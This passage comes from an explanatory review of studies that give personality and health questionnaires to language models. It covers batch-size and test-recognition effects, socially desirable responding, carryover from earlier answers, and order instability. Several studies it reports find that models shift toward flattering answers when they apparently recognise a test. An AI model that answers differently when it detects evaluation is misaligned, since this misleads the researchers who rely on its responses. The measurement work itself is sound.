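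3m + 4.20(1 − m) = 3.25,

which gives m = 0.79. The same calculation for neuroticism, 3m + 2.02(1 − m) = 2.87, gives m = 0.87. GPT-4 would have to fall back on the midpoint for about eight or nine out of every ten single items. That is a lot, though not absurd for a chatbot of 2023, and counting the 3s in the published conversations would settle it.

Naming the test doesn't distinguish this explanation from a bias toward flattering answers, because the words "Big Five personality survey" might lead GPT-4 to rate itself more favorably, or they might just make clear that it should give a definite rating.

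Salecha and colleagues found the shift at every temperature they tried, from 0 to 1.2. Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. Completely random ratings from 1 to 5 average 3, so noisy answers to single items would pull the scores towards the middle. But at temperature 0 the model almost always picks its most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain why the single-item scores stayed near 3.

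More context can also move ratings towards the middle of the scale. In Kreutner and colleagues' survey of feelings towards social groups, this happened to some of Llama-3.3-70B's ratings when the prompt included earlier questions and answers.

### What happens when every item is reverse-keyed

Salecha and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire in two further versions, one with only normally keyed items and one with only reverse-keyed items, which they produced by adding negations. GPT-4's average shift between single items and batches of 20 was as follows:

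| Version | Average shift | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questionnaire | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| All items normally keyed | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| All items reverse-keyed | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The researchers tested whether the shift was just acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If larger batches only made GPT-4 agree more, its conscientiousness score would have fallen when every item was reverse-keyed, because agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers the score. The score still shifted towards the desirable end, so acquiescence can't be the whole explanation.

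Acquiescence doesn't explain the smaller shift very well either. If it simply added to the shift on normally keyed items and subtracted from it on reverse-keyed ones, a questionnaire with an even mix of both should show a shift of about 0.57, halfway between those of the other two versions. The shift on the standard questionnaire was 0.81, larger than both. The negated wording may have weakened the effect, perhaps because GPT-4 had trouble with clumsy statements, but the experiment doesn't show this.

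The smaller shift also doesn't support either remaining explanation. A model that gives socially desirable answers can disagree with unflattering statements as easily as it agrees with flattering ones, and a model that only uses more of the scale can disagree as strongly as it agrees.

Salecha and colleagues suggest reverse-keying as the most straightforward remedy, since it roughly halved the shift. But in the interview with Stanford HAI, Salecha said that even this did not work very well. Reversing every item also removes the protection that mixed keying offers against a respondent who agrees with everything.

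### Health questionnaires, one item at a time or whole

The closest thing to a replication uses health questionnaires. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) tested late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 in April 2025. He told each model to imagine being a random member of the public and gave it four questionnaires, on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. Each model answered each questionnaire 100 times with the items given one at a time and 100 times with the whole questionnaire in one prompt.

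In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the scores were significantly healthier when all the items were in the prompt. This table gives the range of the four models' average scores, next to averages from large human samples:

| Questionnaire | Isolated | Whole-inventory | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | 2.7–3.2 |
| Depression (0 to 27) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | 2.7–3.1 |
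| Alcohol use (0 to 40) | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (up to 100, higher is healthier) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

Both exceptions concerned alcohol. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini reported *more* drinking when it saw the whole questionnaire, with its score rising from 2.47 to 5.16. The bigger models did not consistently shift more. On anxiety and depression, GPT-4o mini shifted the most and o1 the least.

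The anxiety scores are evidence against the midpoint explanation. The middle of that scale is 10.5. All four models scored above it, on the anxious side, when given isolated items, and below it when given the whole questionnaire. If isolated items had only pushed calm answers towards the middle, the scores would not have passed 10.5. Something else must have changed the answers, at least for these models and this questionnaire. The depression scores are less clear-cut, because GPT-4o and o1 began almost exactly at the middle.

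O'Malley also considers whether mixing items pulls answers towards the middle. He rejects this partly because, he writes, the o1 models' isolated alcohol scores were well above the midpoint. They were actually well below it, at 11.7 and 13.1 on a scale that runs to 40. His conclusion still holds, because both o1 models moved further from the midpoint when given the whole questionnaire.

A harder objection to dismiss is that the healthier scores may be a side effect of the models doing the task better. The models had to answer as a random member of the public, and most people do not have an anxiety disorder. A model that sees all seven anxiety items together may identify them as a screening test and give more typical answers. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the whole-inventory score was also closer to the human average. O'Malley treats the human averages only as a rough guide, because nobody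 knows what sort of person the models were simulating.

Realism explains GPT-4's Big Five scores less convincingly. The model's conscientiousness score overshot the human average of 3.55, and its neuroticism score, already a little below the human average of 3.04, fell further.

O'Malley favours test recognition as the explanation, mainly because of the single-item result from Salecha and colleagues, but he says his own design can't separate it from other effects of a longer prompt. He proposes surrounding each item with neutral filler of the same length as the full questionnaire, so that the model gets a long prompt without the clues that it is being tested. He also warns against overinterpreting his largest standardised effects, because a model gives nearly the same score on every run, and dividing by such a small spread makes even small differences look large.

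### Newer models asked to make a good impression

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Big Five batch-size experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026, so the size of the shift in current models is unknown. Okada and colleagues studied social desirability in newer models, nine of them from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, but they didn't vary the batch size.

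They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had every model answer 60 items as each persona, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to give "a really good impression". They then estimated trait levels with item response theory and calculated an effect size for each trait:

effect size = mean shift across personas / standard deviation of those shifts.

For example, if the shifts averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the effect size would be 2. Salecha and colleagues used human standard deviations as their unit instead, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

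All nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits. Okada and colleagues describe the shift as similar in size to that of people following instructions to fake a personality test. Eichstaedt told Stanford HAI that "You never see this in humans". That may be true of adding a few more items to a page, but people who deliberately try to look good can shift their scores a great deal.

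The prompt Okada and colleagues print for these ratings contains one item and asks for one number. Presenting items singly therefore doesn't prevent flattering answers when something else in the prompt encourages them. Both of their instructions also begin by announcing a personality questionnaire. A similar announcement shifted GPT-4's answers to single items in Salecha and colleagues' experiment, so the "honest" scores may already include some of the effect. Researchers who present items singly to keep a model from recognising the test also have to keep such announcements out of the instructions and the persona prompt.

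As a remedy, Okada and colleagues also tried pairing statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable and asking which one described the respondent better. One pair set "Respect others" against "Remain calm under pressure", both of which had the top desirability rating of 9. With neither option much more flattering than the other, the models' answers differed far less between instructions to answer honestly and instructions to make a good impression, often hardly at all. The scores also matched the personas' known profiles somewhat less well, although the comparison put the pairs at a slight disadvantage because they gave 30 answers instead of 60.

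These pairs could help explain the batch-size effect. If scores for GPT-4 and its successors shift because the models favor socially desirable answers, the scores should change little when the models are given 20 matched pairs at once instead of one. A large shift would need another explanation.

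## Do a model's earlier answers pull its later ones?

Naming the test was enough to shift GPT-4's answers to single items, so part of the effect of a shared prompt doesn't depend on earlier answers. But earlier answers may also have an effect, because in a sequential run a model answers item 60 with 59 of its own ratings in the context. It can follow those ratings just because they are part of the text it is continuing, even without the desire to look consistent that people often have in that position.

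### Repeating the number or inferring the respondent

Language models learn to continue text, and a half-finished questionnaire contains two patterns a model could continue. The first is the run of numbers or letters. After four ratings of 5, another 5 looks likely whatever the next statement is about. The second is the person the answers describe. Someone who strongly agrees that they trust what people say will probably disagree that they distrust people.

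Two items keyed in opposite directions show the difference. Suppose the model has already rated "I trust what people say" and now receives "I distrust people":

| First rating | Second rating if the model repeats the number | Second rating if it infers the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

In the top row, repetition gives the pair a trait score of 3.0 after the flip, and inference gives 5.0. On a questionnaire with mixed keying, repetition therefore pulls trait scores towards the middle, while inference pushes them towards whichever end the early answers were closer to. The two predictions are the same when the first rating is 3 or when both items are keyed the same way.

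A model can give the same rating to every item without seeing its earlier answers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with every item in a fresh context. Five of the models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-8B, returned the same number for all 300 items. A researcher who sees repeated ratings in a running conversation therefore needs the same model's ratings of isolated items before attributing the repetition to earlier answers.

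### Consistency across runs in CAPE

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made the main comparison of isolated and sequential administration in *CAPE* (Context-Aware Personality Evaluation). They call isolated administration a "Disney World" test because chatbots in real use usually answer partway through a conversation. They gave seven models released between 2022 and 2024 120 Big Five items from the Machine Personality Inventory, both in isolation and in sequence. For each item, the model chose a letter from A (very accurate) to E (very inaccurate).

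They tested whether a model gives the same answers when incidental details change. For each form, they varied one detail at a time and made three runs, one per variant. The details were the temperature, the wording of the answer options, their order, the wording of the instruction, and the wording of the items. Three identical runs served as a baseline. They kept the temperature at 0 except when varying it, and kept the items in the same order in all three runs.

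Four measures describe how well the three runs agree:

- The total agreement rate is the percentage of items with the same score in all three runs. Random answers on a five-point scale would agree on 1/5 × 1/5, or 4 per cent, of the items.
- The average distance is the mean gap between two runs on the same item, in scale points.
- Trajectory consistency compares the shape of the runs. It smooths each run's sequence of scores, rescales it, fits a curve with a band of uncertainty around it, and calculates how much of the area covered by the three bands is common to all of them.
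- OCEAN consistency makes the same comparison with the five trait scores in place of the individual answers.

The agreement rate is the easiest to interpret. This table gives it for isolated administration, then for sequential:

| Model | Temperature | Option wording | Option order | Instruction | Item wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.8 → 71.7 | 11.7 → 70.0 | 11.7 → 59.2 | 25.8 → 20.8 | 71.7 → 60.0 |
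| GPT-4-Turbo | 70.8 → 90.0 | 69.2 → 92.5 | 45.0 → 90.8 | 52.5 → 32.5 | 54.2 → 85.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 90.0 → 93.3 | 59.2 → 75.8 | 36.7 → 40.8 | 45.8 → 65.8 | 57.5 → 65.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 71.7 → 67.5 | 25.0 → 34.2 | 24.2 → 43.3 | 25.8 → 32.5 | 28.3 → 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0 → 24.2 | 39.2 → 45.8 | 8.3 → 25.8 | 39.2 → 16.7 | 55.0 → 50.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.3 → 94.2 | 49.2 → 83.3 | 32.5 → 35.8 | 13.3 → 76.7 | 46.7 → 73.3 |
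| Llama-3.1-405B | 45.8 → 57.5 | 61.7 → 36.7 | 54.2 → 66.7 | 43.3 → 43.3 | 54.2 → 63.3 |

Asking the items in sequence raised agreement between runs in 26 of the 35 comparisons, lowered it in eight and left one unchanged. In one of the largest gains, GPT-4-Turbo gave identical answers after the order of the options changed on 45.0 per cent of the items in isolation and 90.8 per cent in sequence. But when the instruction changed, its agreement was lower in sequence than in isolation (32.5 against 52.5 per cent), and the average gap between two runs was larger (0.97 against 0.63 points).

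Sandhan and colleagues attribute this loss to GPT-4-Turbo's heavy training to follow instructions, which may make it sensitive to small differences between instructions. They say the models that do worse with history tend to be small and poor at learning from context. Llama-3.1-8B fits that description, but GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-405B don't.

Carryover could explain both the gains and the losses. If a model repeated its first answer for the rest of the questionnaire, its three runs would agree on every item when they all started with the same answer, and on no item when one started differently. Real models are less extreme, but a shared context keeps a run consistent with its own early answers, so runs that start differently can continue to differ. A changed instruction might well alter the first few answers. Comparing where GPT-4-Turbo's runs first diverge with how well they agree afterwards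 would test this explanation.

The same reasoning is grounds for caution about individual figures in the table. When given one at a time, 120 items are close to 120 separate tests of agreement, but in sequence a few early answers can determine many later ones. Each figure also comes from only three runs. The overall tendency towards more agreement is therefore better supported than any single increase or decrease.

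A model can show high agreement without understanding the items. In the option-order test, each letter kept its meaning wherever it appeared in the list, so A always stood for "strongly agree". A model that answered A every time would therefore have shown perfect agreement.

For Claude-3.5-Haiku, the effect of asking items in sequence depends on the measure. Its agreement rate rose in four of the five tests, but OCEAN consistency, which compares trait scores, fell in all five. When the items were reworded, the share of identical answers rose from 28.3 to 65.0 per cent in sequence, while OCEAN consistency fell from 83.2 to 66.2. Rescaling may partly explain the fall, because if a run's five trait scores are close together, stretching them to a standard spread magnifies small differences between runs.

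Sandhan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but left it out of their main results because conversation history made it much less consistent. The full-size version gave identical answers on 64.2 per cent of items in isolation and 14.2 per cent in sequence. Across runs, the model's written reasoning showed that it sometimes looked for the pattern the user seemed to expect, sometimes tried to match earlier answers, and sometimes went with the majority of them. This is the result in CAPE that most needs replicating, because many newer models also reason before they answer. PERSIST, a study covered in the next section, found that conversation history also made small models' answers less steady.

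### Steadier answers, but a different profile

A model can give the same answers every time it takes a questionnaire in sequence and still show a different personality when it answers each item in isolation. Sandhan and colleagues compared each item's score under the two methods. A difference of 4 points means the model went from one end of the scale to the other. All four models in this comparison changed some answers. Gemini-1.5-Flash changed least, followed by Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4-Turbo, and GPT-3.5-Turbo changed most. The two GPT models' trait scores also changed most.

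To find out which profile is more accurate, Sandhan and colleagues used 32 fictional characters, from works such as *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*, whose Big Five traits human annotators had scored. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played each character, using descriptions and sample dialogue, and filled in the 44-item Big Five Inventory in both forms. Alignment with the annotators is scored out of 100, and the mean error is the average distance from their scores. The errors are too large for a five-point scale, so these scores must be on a wider one.

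| Respondent | Alignment | Mean error | Identical answers in three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.44 | 8.21 | 4.55 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, isolated | 67.92 | 6.94 | 34.78 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, sequential | 68.69 | 6.45 | 51.03 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, isolated | 68.62 | 6.67 | 34.57 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, sequential | 68.93 | 6.42 | 48.07 |

Both models' answers were closer to the annotators' when the items were given in sequence, which Sandhan and colleagues take as evidence for that form. Alignment improved by an average of 0.54 points, on a measure where random answers score 67.44. The best result is only 1.49 points above chance, so the measure barely distinguishes playing Harry Potter from picking letters at random. Mean error separates them better. GPT-4-Turbo's error was 1.54 points below that of random answers when it answered items in isolation, and another 0.25 points lower when the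 earlier answers were kept in its history.

Agreement between runs rose far more than accuracy did. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of identical answers increased by almost half, while the error fell by 7 per cent, so the added consistency did little to make the characters more faithful.

### How much of the history matters

Next, Sandhan and colleagues varied how much history they included in GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt. They kept only the most recent questions and answers, then gradually increased the number they kept. As the number grew, the sequence of scores came to resemble the one from the full-history run. They conclude that the model learns how to respond from its earlier answers, which act as examples. This is known as in-context learning.

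Some of this convergence was inevitable, because the prompt gets closer to the full history as the researchers keep more answers. The speed of convergence would be informative. If three recent answers had almost the same effect as a hundred, simple repetition would be a more plausible explanation than a gradually built picture of the respondent. Even then, answers from more than three items back could have had an indirect influence, because the prompt for each recent answer also included the ones before it.

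### Replacing every earlier answer with the midpoint

In a more direct test, Sandhan and colleagues rewrote the transcript so that the model appeared to have answered C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", to every previous item. When the transcript was not altered, the models chose C for only two or three of the 120 items.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo now chose C for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to C completely. Nothing else in the prompt had changed, so this is strong evidence that earlier answers can change later ones.

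The test doesn't fully support Sandhan and colleagues' conclusion that Gemini and Llama answer purely from the history, while the GPT models also rely on an intrinsic personality. As the table of trust items showed, repetition and inference make the same prediction when the earlier answers are 3s. Gemini may have copied the letter C, or it may have inferred that this respondent has no strong views about anything. The GPT models' other 85 to 90 answers don't demonstrate a personality either. Those models may be reluctant to choose the middle option, and some of those answers could have moved from A to B, which a count of Cs wouldn't show.

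A history in which every answer is C is also unlike a real one. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B followed the false history more closely than the GPT models did, but they changed their answers less in genuine runs. One reason may be that real answers to mixed items vary, so the model has no single letter to repeat.

A better false history would use different letters to express the same trait. The researcher could fill in the extraversion items as a very outgoing person would, choosing A for half of them and E for the reverse-keyed half, and then ask a new item. A model that repeats earlier letters would favor neither A nor E, while one that infers the respondent's personality would pick whichever letter means "outgoing".

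Sandhan and colleagues came closer to this by analyzing pairs of items, 38 with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 with opposite meanings, such as the two trust items. The models mostly answered similar items alike but often didn't give opposite answers to opposite items, which is what we would expect if they were repeating earlier answers.

However, a tendency to agree with everything would produce it too, and models can have that tendency without seeing earlier answers. The scoring is also somewhat unclear. Sandhan and colleagues say they compared "response scores", and elsewhere they calculate scores after flipping the reverse-keyed items. If they did that here, a perfectly coherent respondent would have failed on the opposite pairs, because the flip turns a 5 and a 1 into two 5s.

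They also gave the questionnaire in three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. The trait scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed much the same. The scores of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that had switched entirely to option C, changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. Strong dependence on recent answers would explain both the switch to option C and the sensitivity to order, since rearranging the items changes which answers are recent.

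### The effect of a single earlier answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the influence of one answer at a time. He asked a model a question, such as "Is chess a sport?", and inserted Yes or No as its reply. He then asked a different question about the same subject, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?". The Yes and No versions of each conversation differed in a single token, so any difference in the second answer must have come from the first.

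The size of the effect, which Armstrong calls the coupling, is

κ = ℓ(second answer | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second answer | first answer No),

where ℓ is the log-odds of Yes, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. If the second answer is Yes with probability 0.7 after a Yes and 0.6 after a No, the coupling is 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44. A positive value means that the first answer pulled the second in its own direction. Plain repetition should make every value positive.

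Across 22 open-weight models and 3,600 pairs of questions, Qwen3-0.6B was the only model whose first answer always pulled the second towards it. A first Yes made a second Yes more likely for every pair, and switching the first answer moved the probability of a second Yes by an average of 71 percentage points. In the other 21 models, the probability moved by 6 to 22 points on average, and a first Yes made a second Yes more likely for between 12 and 93 per cent of pairs, so most models were not simply copying their earlier answer.

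Inference accounts for some of the negative values. If a tomato is a fruit, it is less likely to be a vegetable. But a respondent who calls most judges honest should also call them trustworthy, and many other pairs are related in a similar way. Sensible inference therefore seems unlikely to explain why 88 per cent of the pairs were negative in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. That model may have a general tendency to balance a Yes with a No. Its results also depended on the prompt, with 12 per cent of pairs positive when it was told to answer as a survey respondent and 81 per cent when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant.

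Armstrong also looked inside the models. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the list for an inserted No from the list for an inserted Yes gives a direction, which describes how the answer changes the model's internal state. In each model, these directions shared a component across topics as different as food and politicians. When he removed that component from the calculation, at most 17 per cent of the coupling remained. Removing a random direction instead left most of the coupling.

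An earlier answer therefore seems to leave a fairly general trace of yes or no, and the next question largely determines whether that trace makes another Yes more or less likely. This makes it harder to distinguish repetition from inference. The share of positive pairs also depends on training. It was 93 per cent in the base version of Mistral-7B and 48 per cent after its developers trained it to follow instructions.

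One earlier answer can affect a model quite differently from a hundred. Llama-3.1-8B switched entirely to option C when every answer in its history was C, but in Armstrong's experiment a single answer pulled its next one the same way in only 19 per cent of pairs. The questions and prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers can't predict the effect of a long questionnaire by studying neighbouring items. Armstrong used yes/no questions with inserted answers, and nobody knows whether five-point ratings that a model generated itself have a similar effect.

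### Using one questionnaire to answer another

Carryover can also cross from one trait to another, since someone who describes themselves as anxious might also be lonely. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested how well models make such connections. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which covered empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, self-image, life satisfaction and loneliness. They put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and asked the model to answer items from the other six as that student would, repeating this with each questionnaire as the source.

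The researchers gave the model each new item in a separate call, so the prompt never included its earlier answers. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and compared the correlations between the models' scores with those between the students' scores.

The larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations well but exaggerated it. For Qwen 14B Instruct, the model's correlations and the human ones correlated at 0.81. The slope relating the model's correlations to the human ones was 1.53, so where two human correlations differed by 0.20, the model's differed by about 0.31. The smallest Qwen model had a slope of 0.52, and its correlations were weaker than the human ones.

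Measurement error might explain some of the exaggeration. Random error in the students' answers weakens the correlations between their scores, so a model that had learned the true connections would appear to overstate them. When Hsu and colleagues corrected for this using whole questionnaires, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39. When they corrected all 16 subscales separately, the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92. They attribute the drop to subscales with only two items, whose error is hard to estimate. When they kept only the five most reliable subscales, the slopes rose above 1 again. The exaggeration is clear before correction, but how much remains afterwards depends on which scales are used.

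Copying specific answers from the prompt can't easily produce such a pattern, because the questionnaires ask about different things and use rating scales of different lengths. Hsu and colleagues also found that the models did no better on pairs of subscales from the questionnaire in the prompt, for which the relevant answers were in view. The models' correlations differed from the human ones by 0.293 on average for those pairs and by 0.284 for pairs from different questionnaires.

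Models may still repeat earlier answers in a more general way. Subscales that were unrelated among the students tended to have mildly positive correlations in the models, typically around 0.10. A model would produce this pattern if it gave high numbers to anyone who had used high numbers, particularly since three of the seven questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items. Hsu and colleagues mention a tendency to agree as one of several possible causes, but they did not test them.

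They then looked for the same connections inside the models. For each of the 16 subscales, they filled the prompt with either extremely high or extremely low answers and had the model reply to everyday questions, such as how it spends a weekend. The difference between the average internal states in the two cases gave a direction for that subscale. If a model organises these traits as people's answers do, the more strongly two subscales are correlated in people, the more alike their directions should be. The match was 0.66 in Qwen 14B Instruct and never exceeded 0.14 in the base versions.

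In another test, they used the model's internal state just before it answered an item to predict the real student's score on a questionnaire that wasn't in the prompt. For Llama 8B Instruct, 78 of 96 predictions were better than chance, though the average correlation was only 0.29. The model's state therefore contained some information about traits for which the prompt contained no answers.

It is uncertain whether the models use these internal patterns to choose their ratings. Models with a closer internal match to the human pattern also tended to exaggerate more, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 14 versions. But the base version of Qwen 14B also exaggerated, with a slope of 1.28, despite having hardly any internal match. In interventions they describe as exploratory, Hsu and colleagues directly changed the internal states of Llama 8B Instruct. Changes along one set of directions shifted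 its ratings in a way that resembled the human correlations (r = 0.28), while another set gave a weaker result that could have been chance.

The experiment shows that models can infer what a respondent is like from a page of ratings. It doesn't show how much they do this without being asked, because the prompt told them to stay consistent with the profile, and the ratings were someone else's. In an ordinary sequential run, the model sees its own earlier ratings and isn't told to be consistent with them.

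Models can also infer far too much from one answer. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 31 models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3 Flash, as simulated survey respondents. The prompts included whether the person found certain changes relevant to them, and the models tended to assume that anyone who found them irrelevant disliked change. Among 263 real respondents, the two answers correlated at only −0.14. One woman reported low relevance and chose the midpoint for disliking change, but Gemini 3 Flash gave her one of the two strongest dislike ratings in all 20 attempts.

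In a sequential run, a model that draws conclusions this readily could build a whole character from one chance rating near the start. If it happens to rate itself as slightly disorganised on item 2, it may answer later items as a disorganised person would, and those answers add to the evidence for that character. Its answers to the items for a trait would then agree closely within each run, even if the next run began with a different rating and produced a different character.

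## Does the order of the items matter?

If one chance rating near the start of a questionnaire can determine the character a model portrays in the rest of its answers, the model's profile should depend on which items come first. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same items in different orders.

Order can't matter in isolated administration, where each prompt contains only one item. It can matter in a sequential run, and the effect is easy to see at temperature 0, where a model should always give the same answer to the same prompt. If the model rates "Is talkative" 4 in one order and 2 in another at that setting, the earlier items or answers must have caused the difference, which is direct evidence of carryover.

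Answers aren't always repeatable, even at temperature 0. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a set-up in which a model's generated answers matched its calculated probabilities when the software handled one prompt at a time, but not when it handled many together. A careful order test should include repeats of the same order, to show how much the answers vary for reasons other than order.

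The absence of an order effect doesn't rule out carryover. A model might recognise a personality test after any five items and describe itself more favourably from then on. Shuffling the items would then change its scores very little.

### 250 orders of the same 71 items

The largest test is PERSIST (Personality Stability in Synthetic Text), which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues report in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026). They combined the 44-item Big Five Inventory with the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism (manipulation and cynicism), narcissism and psychopathy (callousness and impulsivity). They asked the 71 items one by one in a running conversation at temperature 0 and repeated this in 250 random orders. Most of the models were open-weight releases from 2024 and 2025 in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

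For each item, they calculated the standard deviation of its ratings across the 250 orders. A model that rates an item 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that item. An even split between 4 and 5 gives 0.5.

The standard deviations fell as the models got larger, but they were still above 0.3 in models with more than 400 billion parameters. That last figure is based on very few models, since only Llama-3.1-405B and two DeepSeek models in the study are known to be that large.

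Larger models also described themselves more favourably. They scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits, with some scores outside the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that this may partly explain why the larger models' answers were steadier. A model that rates an item 5 can't go higher, so its answers may vary less even if its self-description is no more settled.

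At temperature 0, the model always gives its most probable rating, which isolates the effect of order but distorts the size of that effect. If the model assigns 51 per cent to a 4 and 49 per cent to a 5, a tiny change in context can move the rating by one point. Yet a fall in the probability of a 4 from 95 to 55 per cent doesn't change the rating.

Tosato and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty with perplexity, which for a single answer is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain, and 2 means it gave the answer a probability of one half. Across items, perplexity correlated with the standard deviation at 0.47, so near-ties probably explain some but not all of the order effect.

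They also checked whether the ratings varied because items written for people make little sense for a chatbot. They rewrote the items to describe a language model's behaviour, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The ratings varied about as much as before.

In another test, the models received 100 rewordings of each item. For the four models tested with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording the items produced significantly more variation than reordering them. The 19 smaller models showed no significant difference. A researcher who randomises only the item order for a large model may therefore miss the larger variation that comes from wording.

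The persona in the prompt also affected how much the ratings varied. They varied less when the models answered as a Buddhist monk than as a plain assistant, and more when the prompt described a person with schizophrenia. An order effect found with one persona prompt may therefore not hold for another.

### Earlier versions of the study

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) first posted the article as a preprint, with larger headline figures. According to the preprint's abstract, reordering the questions moved scores by an average of 20 per cent of the scale, and models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.4. The published abstract replaces the first figure with the statement that reordering "can introduce large shifts" and lowers the second to 0.3. Anyone citing the study should use the published figures.

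*LLMs and Personalities*, a 2024 workshop paper by the same group, had already found that answers varied substantially when the researchers shuffled the items of the Big Five Inventory and the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire-Revised. Larger models' answers varied less with most personas. Conversation history unexpectedly made the answers more variable, which PERSIST later confirmed for small models but not for large ones.

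### How much do trait scores move?

PERSIST's variability figures are for single items, but most personality studies report trait scores. The same item-level variation can produce stable or unstable trait scores, depending on whether the scores on a trait's items rise and fall together.

Each of the Short Dark Triad's traits has nine items. Suppose that every item has a standard deviation of 0.4 across orders, and that ρ is the correlation between the shifts of any two items after the reverse-keyed ones have been flipped. The standard deviation of the trait score is then

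0.4 × √([1 + 8ρ] / 9).

| How the items shift | ρ | Standard deviation of the trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.13 |
| Partly together | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Entirely together | 1 | 0.40 |

Extraversion had a standard deviation of 0.90 in the human sample from the GPT-5 study of cooperative behaviour. A shift of 0.13 is small compared with that, but a shift of 0.40 is nearly half a standard deviation.

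The kind of carryover determines which row applies. If a model infers what the respondent is like, a new order may move all its extraversion items in the same direction. If it repeats numbers, the shifts in normal and reverse-keyed items partly cancel once the reverse-keyed ratings are flipped, so the trait score can stay fairly steady even though the individual ratings change a lot.

### Reasoning made the answers less steady

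Tosato and colleagues also tested models that can write out their reasoning before they answer, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in the second half of 2025. They ran each Claude model 70 times and each of the others 250 times, reordering the items between runs.

In OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models, ratings varied more with each increase in reasoning effort, from low to medium to high. In the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude families, they varied more with reasoning than without it. Perplexity generally fell in the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, meaning that they became more certain of each answer even though they were less likely to repeat it in the next run. According to the researchers, the models generated different justifications each time, which led to different ratings.

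This could reflect random sampling rather than a larger order effect. Reasoning models perform poorly at temperature 0, so the researchers used 0.6 for all models in this test. At that setting, a model's answers can differ between two runs even if the order is the same. Writing several sentences before a rating also involves many more random choices than writing a single digit. To separate the two influences, the researchers would need to repeat one order many times and compare the variation between those runs with the variation between orders.

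The evidence was weaker in the preprint, which did not include the GPT-OSS or Claude models. In that version, Tosato and colleagues found no significant overall effect of reasoning on the original questionnaires, though variation seemed to increase in the smallest and largest models. The later result agrees with CAPE, in which DeepSeek-R1 became much less consistent once its earlier answers were in its context.

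### With and without the earlier answers

Tosato and colleagues used the reworded items to test whether conversation history makes a model's answers steadier. Shuffling wouldn't show this, because at temperature 0 a model without history should give identical answers in every order. They measured how much each rating varied between rewordings, first with each item in isolation and then with the earlier questions and answers in the context.

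History made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters considerably less steady and the four larger ones steadier. Both changes were highly significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p < 0.001). With only four models, that test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so the observations must have been individual items rather than models. The result is therefore good evidence that these four models became steadier, but much weaker evidence about large models in general.

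Tosato and colleagues told the models that they were taking part in a psychological evaluation, both in the condition with history and in the one without. A similar announcement had shifted GPT-4's answers to single items, but it can't explain the difference between these two conditions because both included it.

In a small model, a reworded item near the start may change an early answer, which then changes later ones. Larger models may use the earlier items and answers to settle on a consistent way of answering, which would make them less sensitive to the wording of any one item. PERSIST doesn't test either explanation directly.

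For large models, giving the items in a running conversation reduced the variation due to wording but introduced variation due to order, which doesn't arise when each item is given separately.

### One fixed order in a Korean survey

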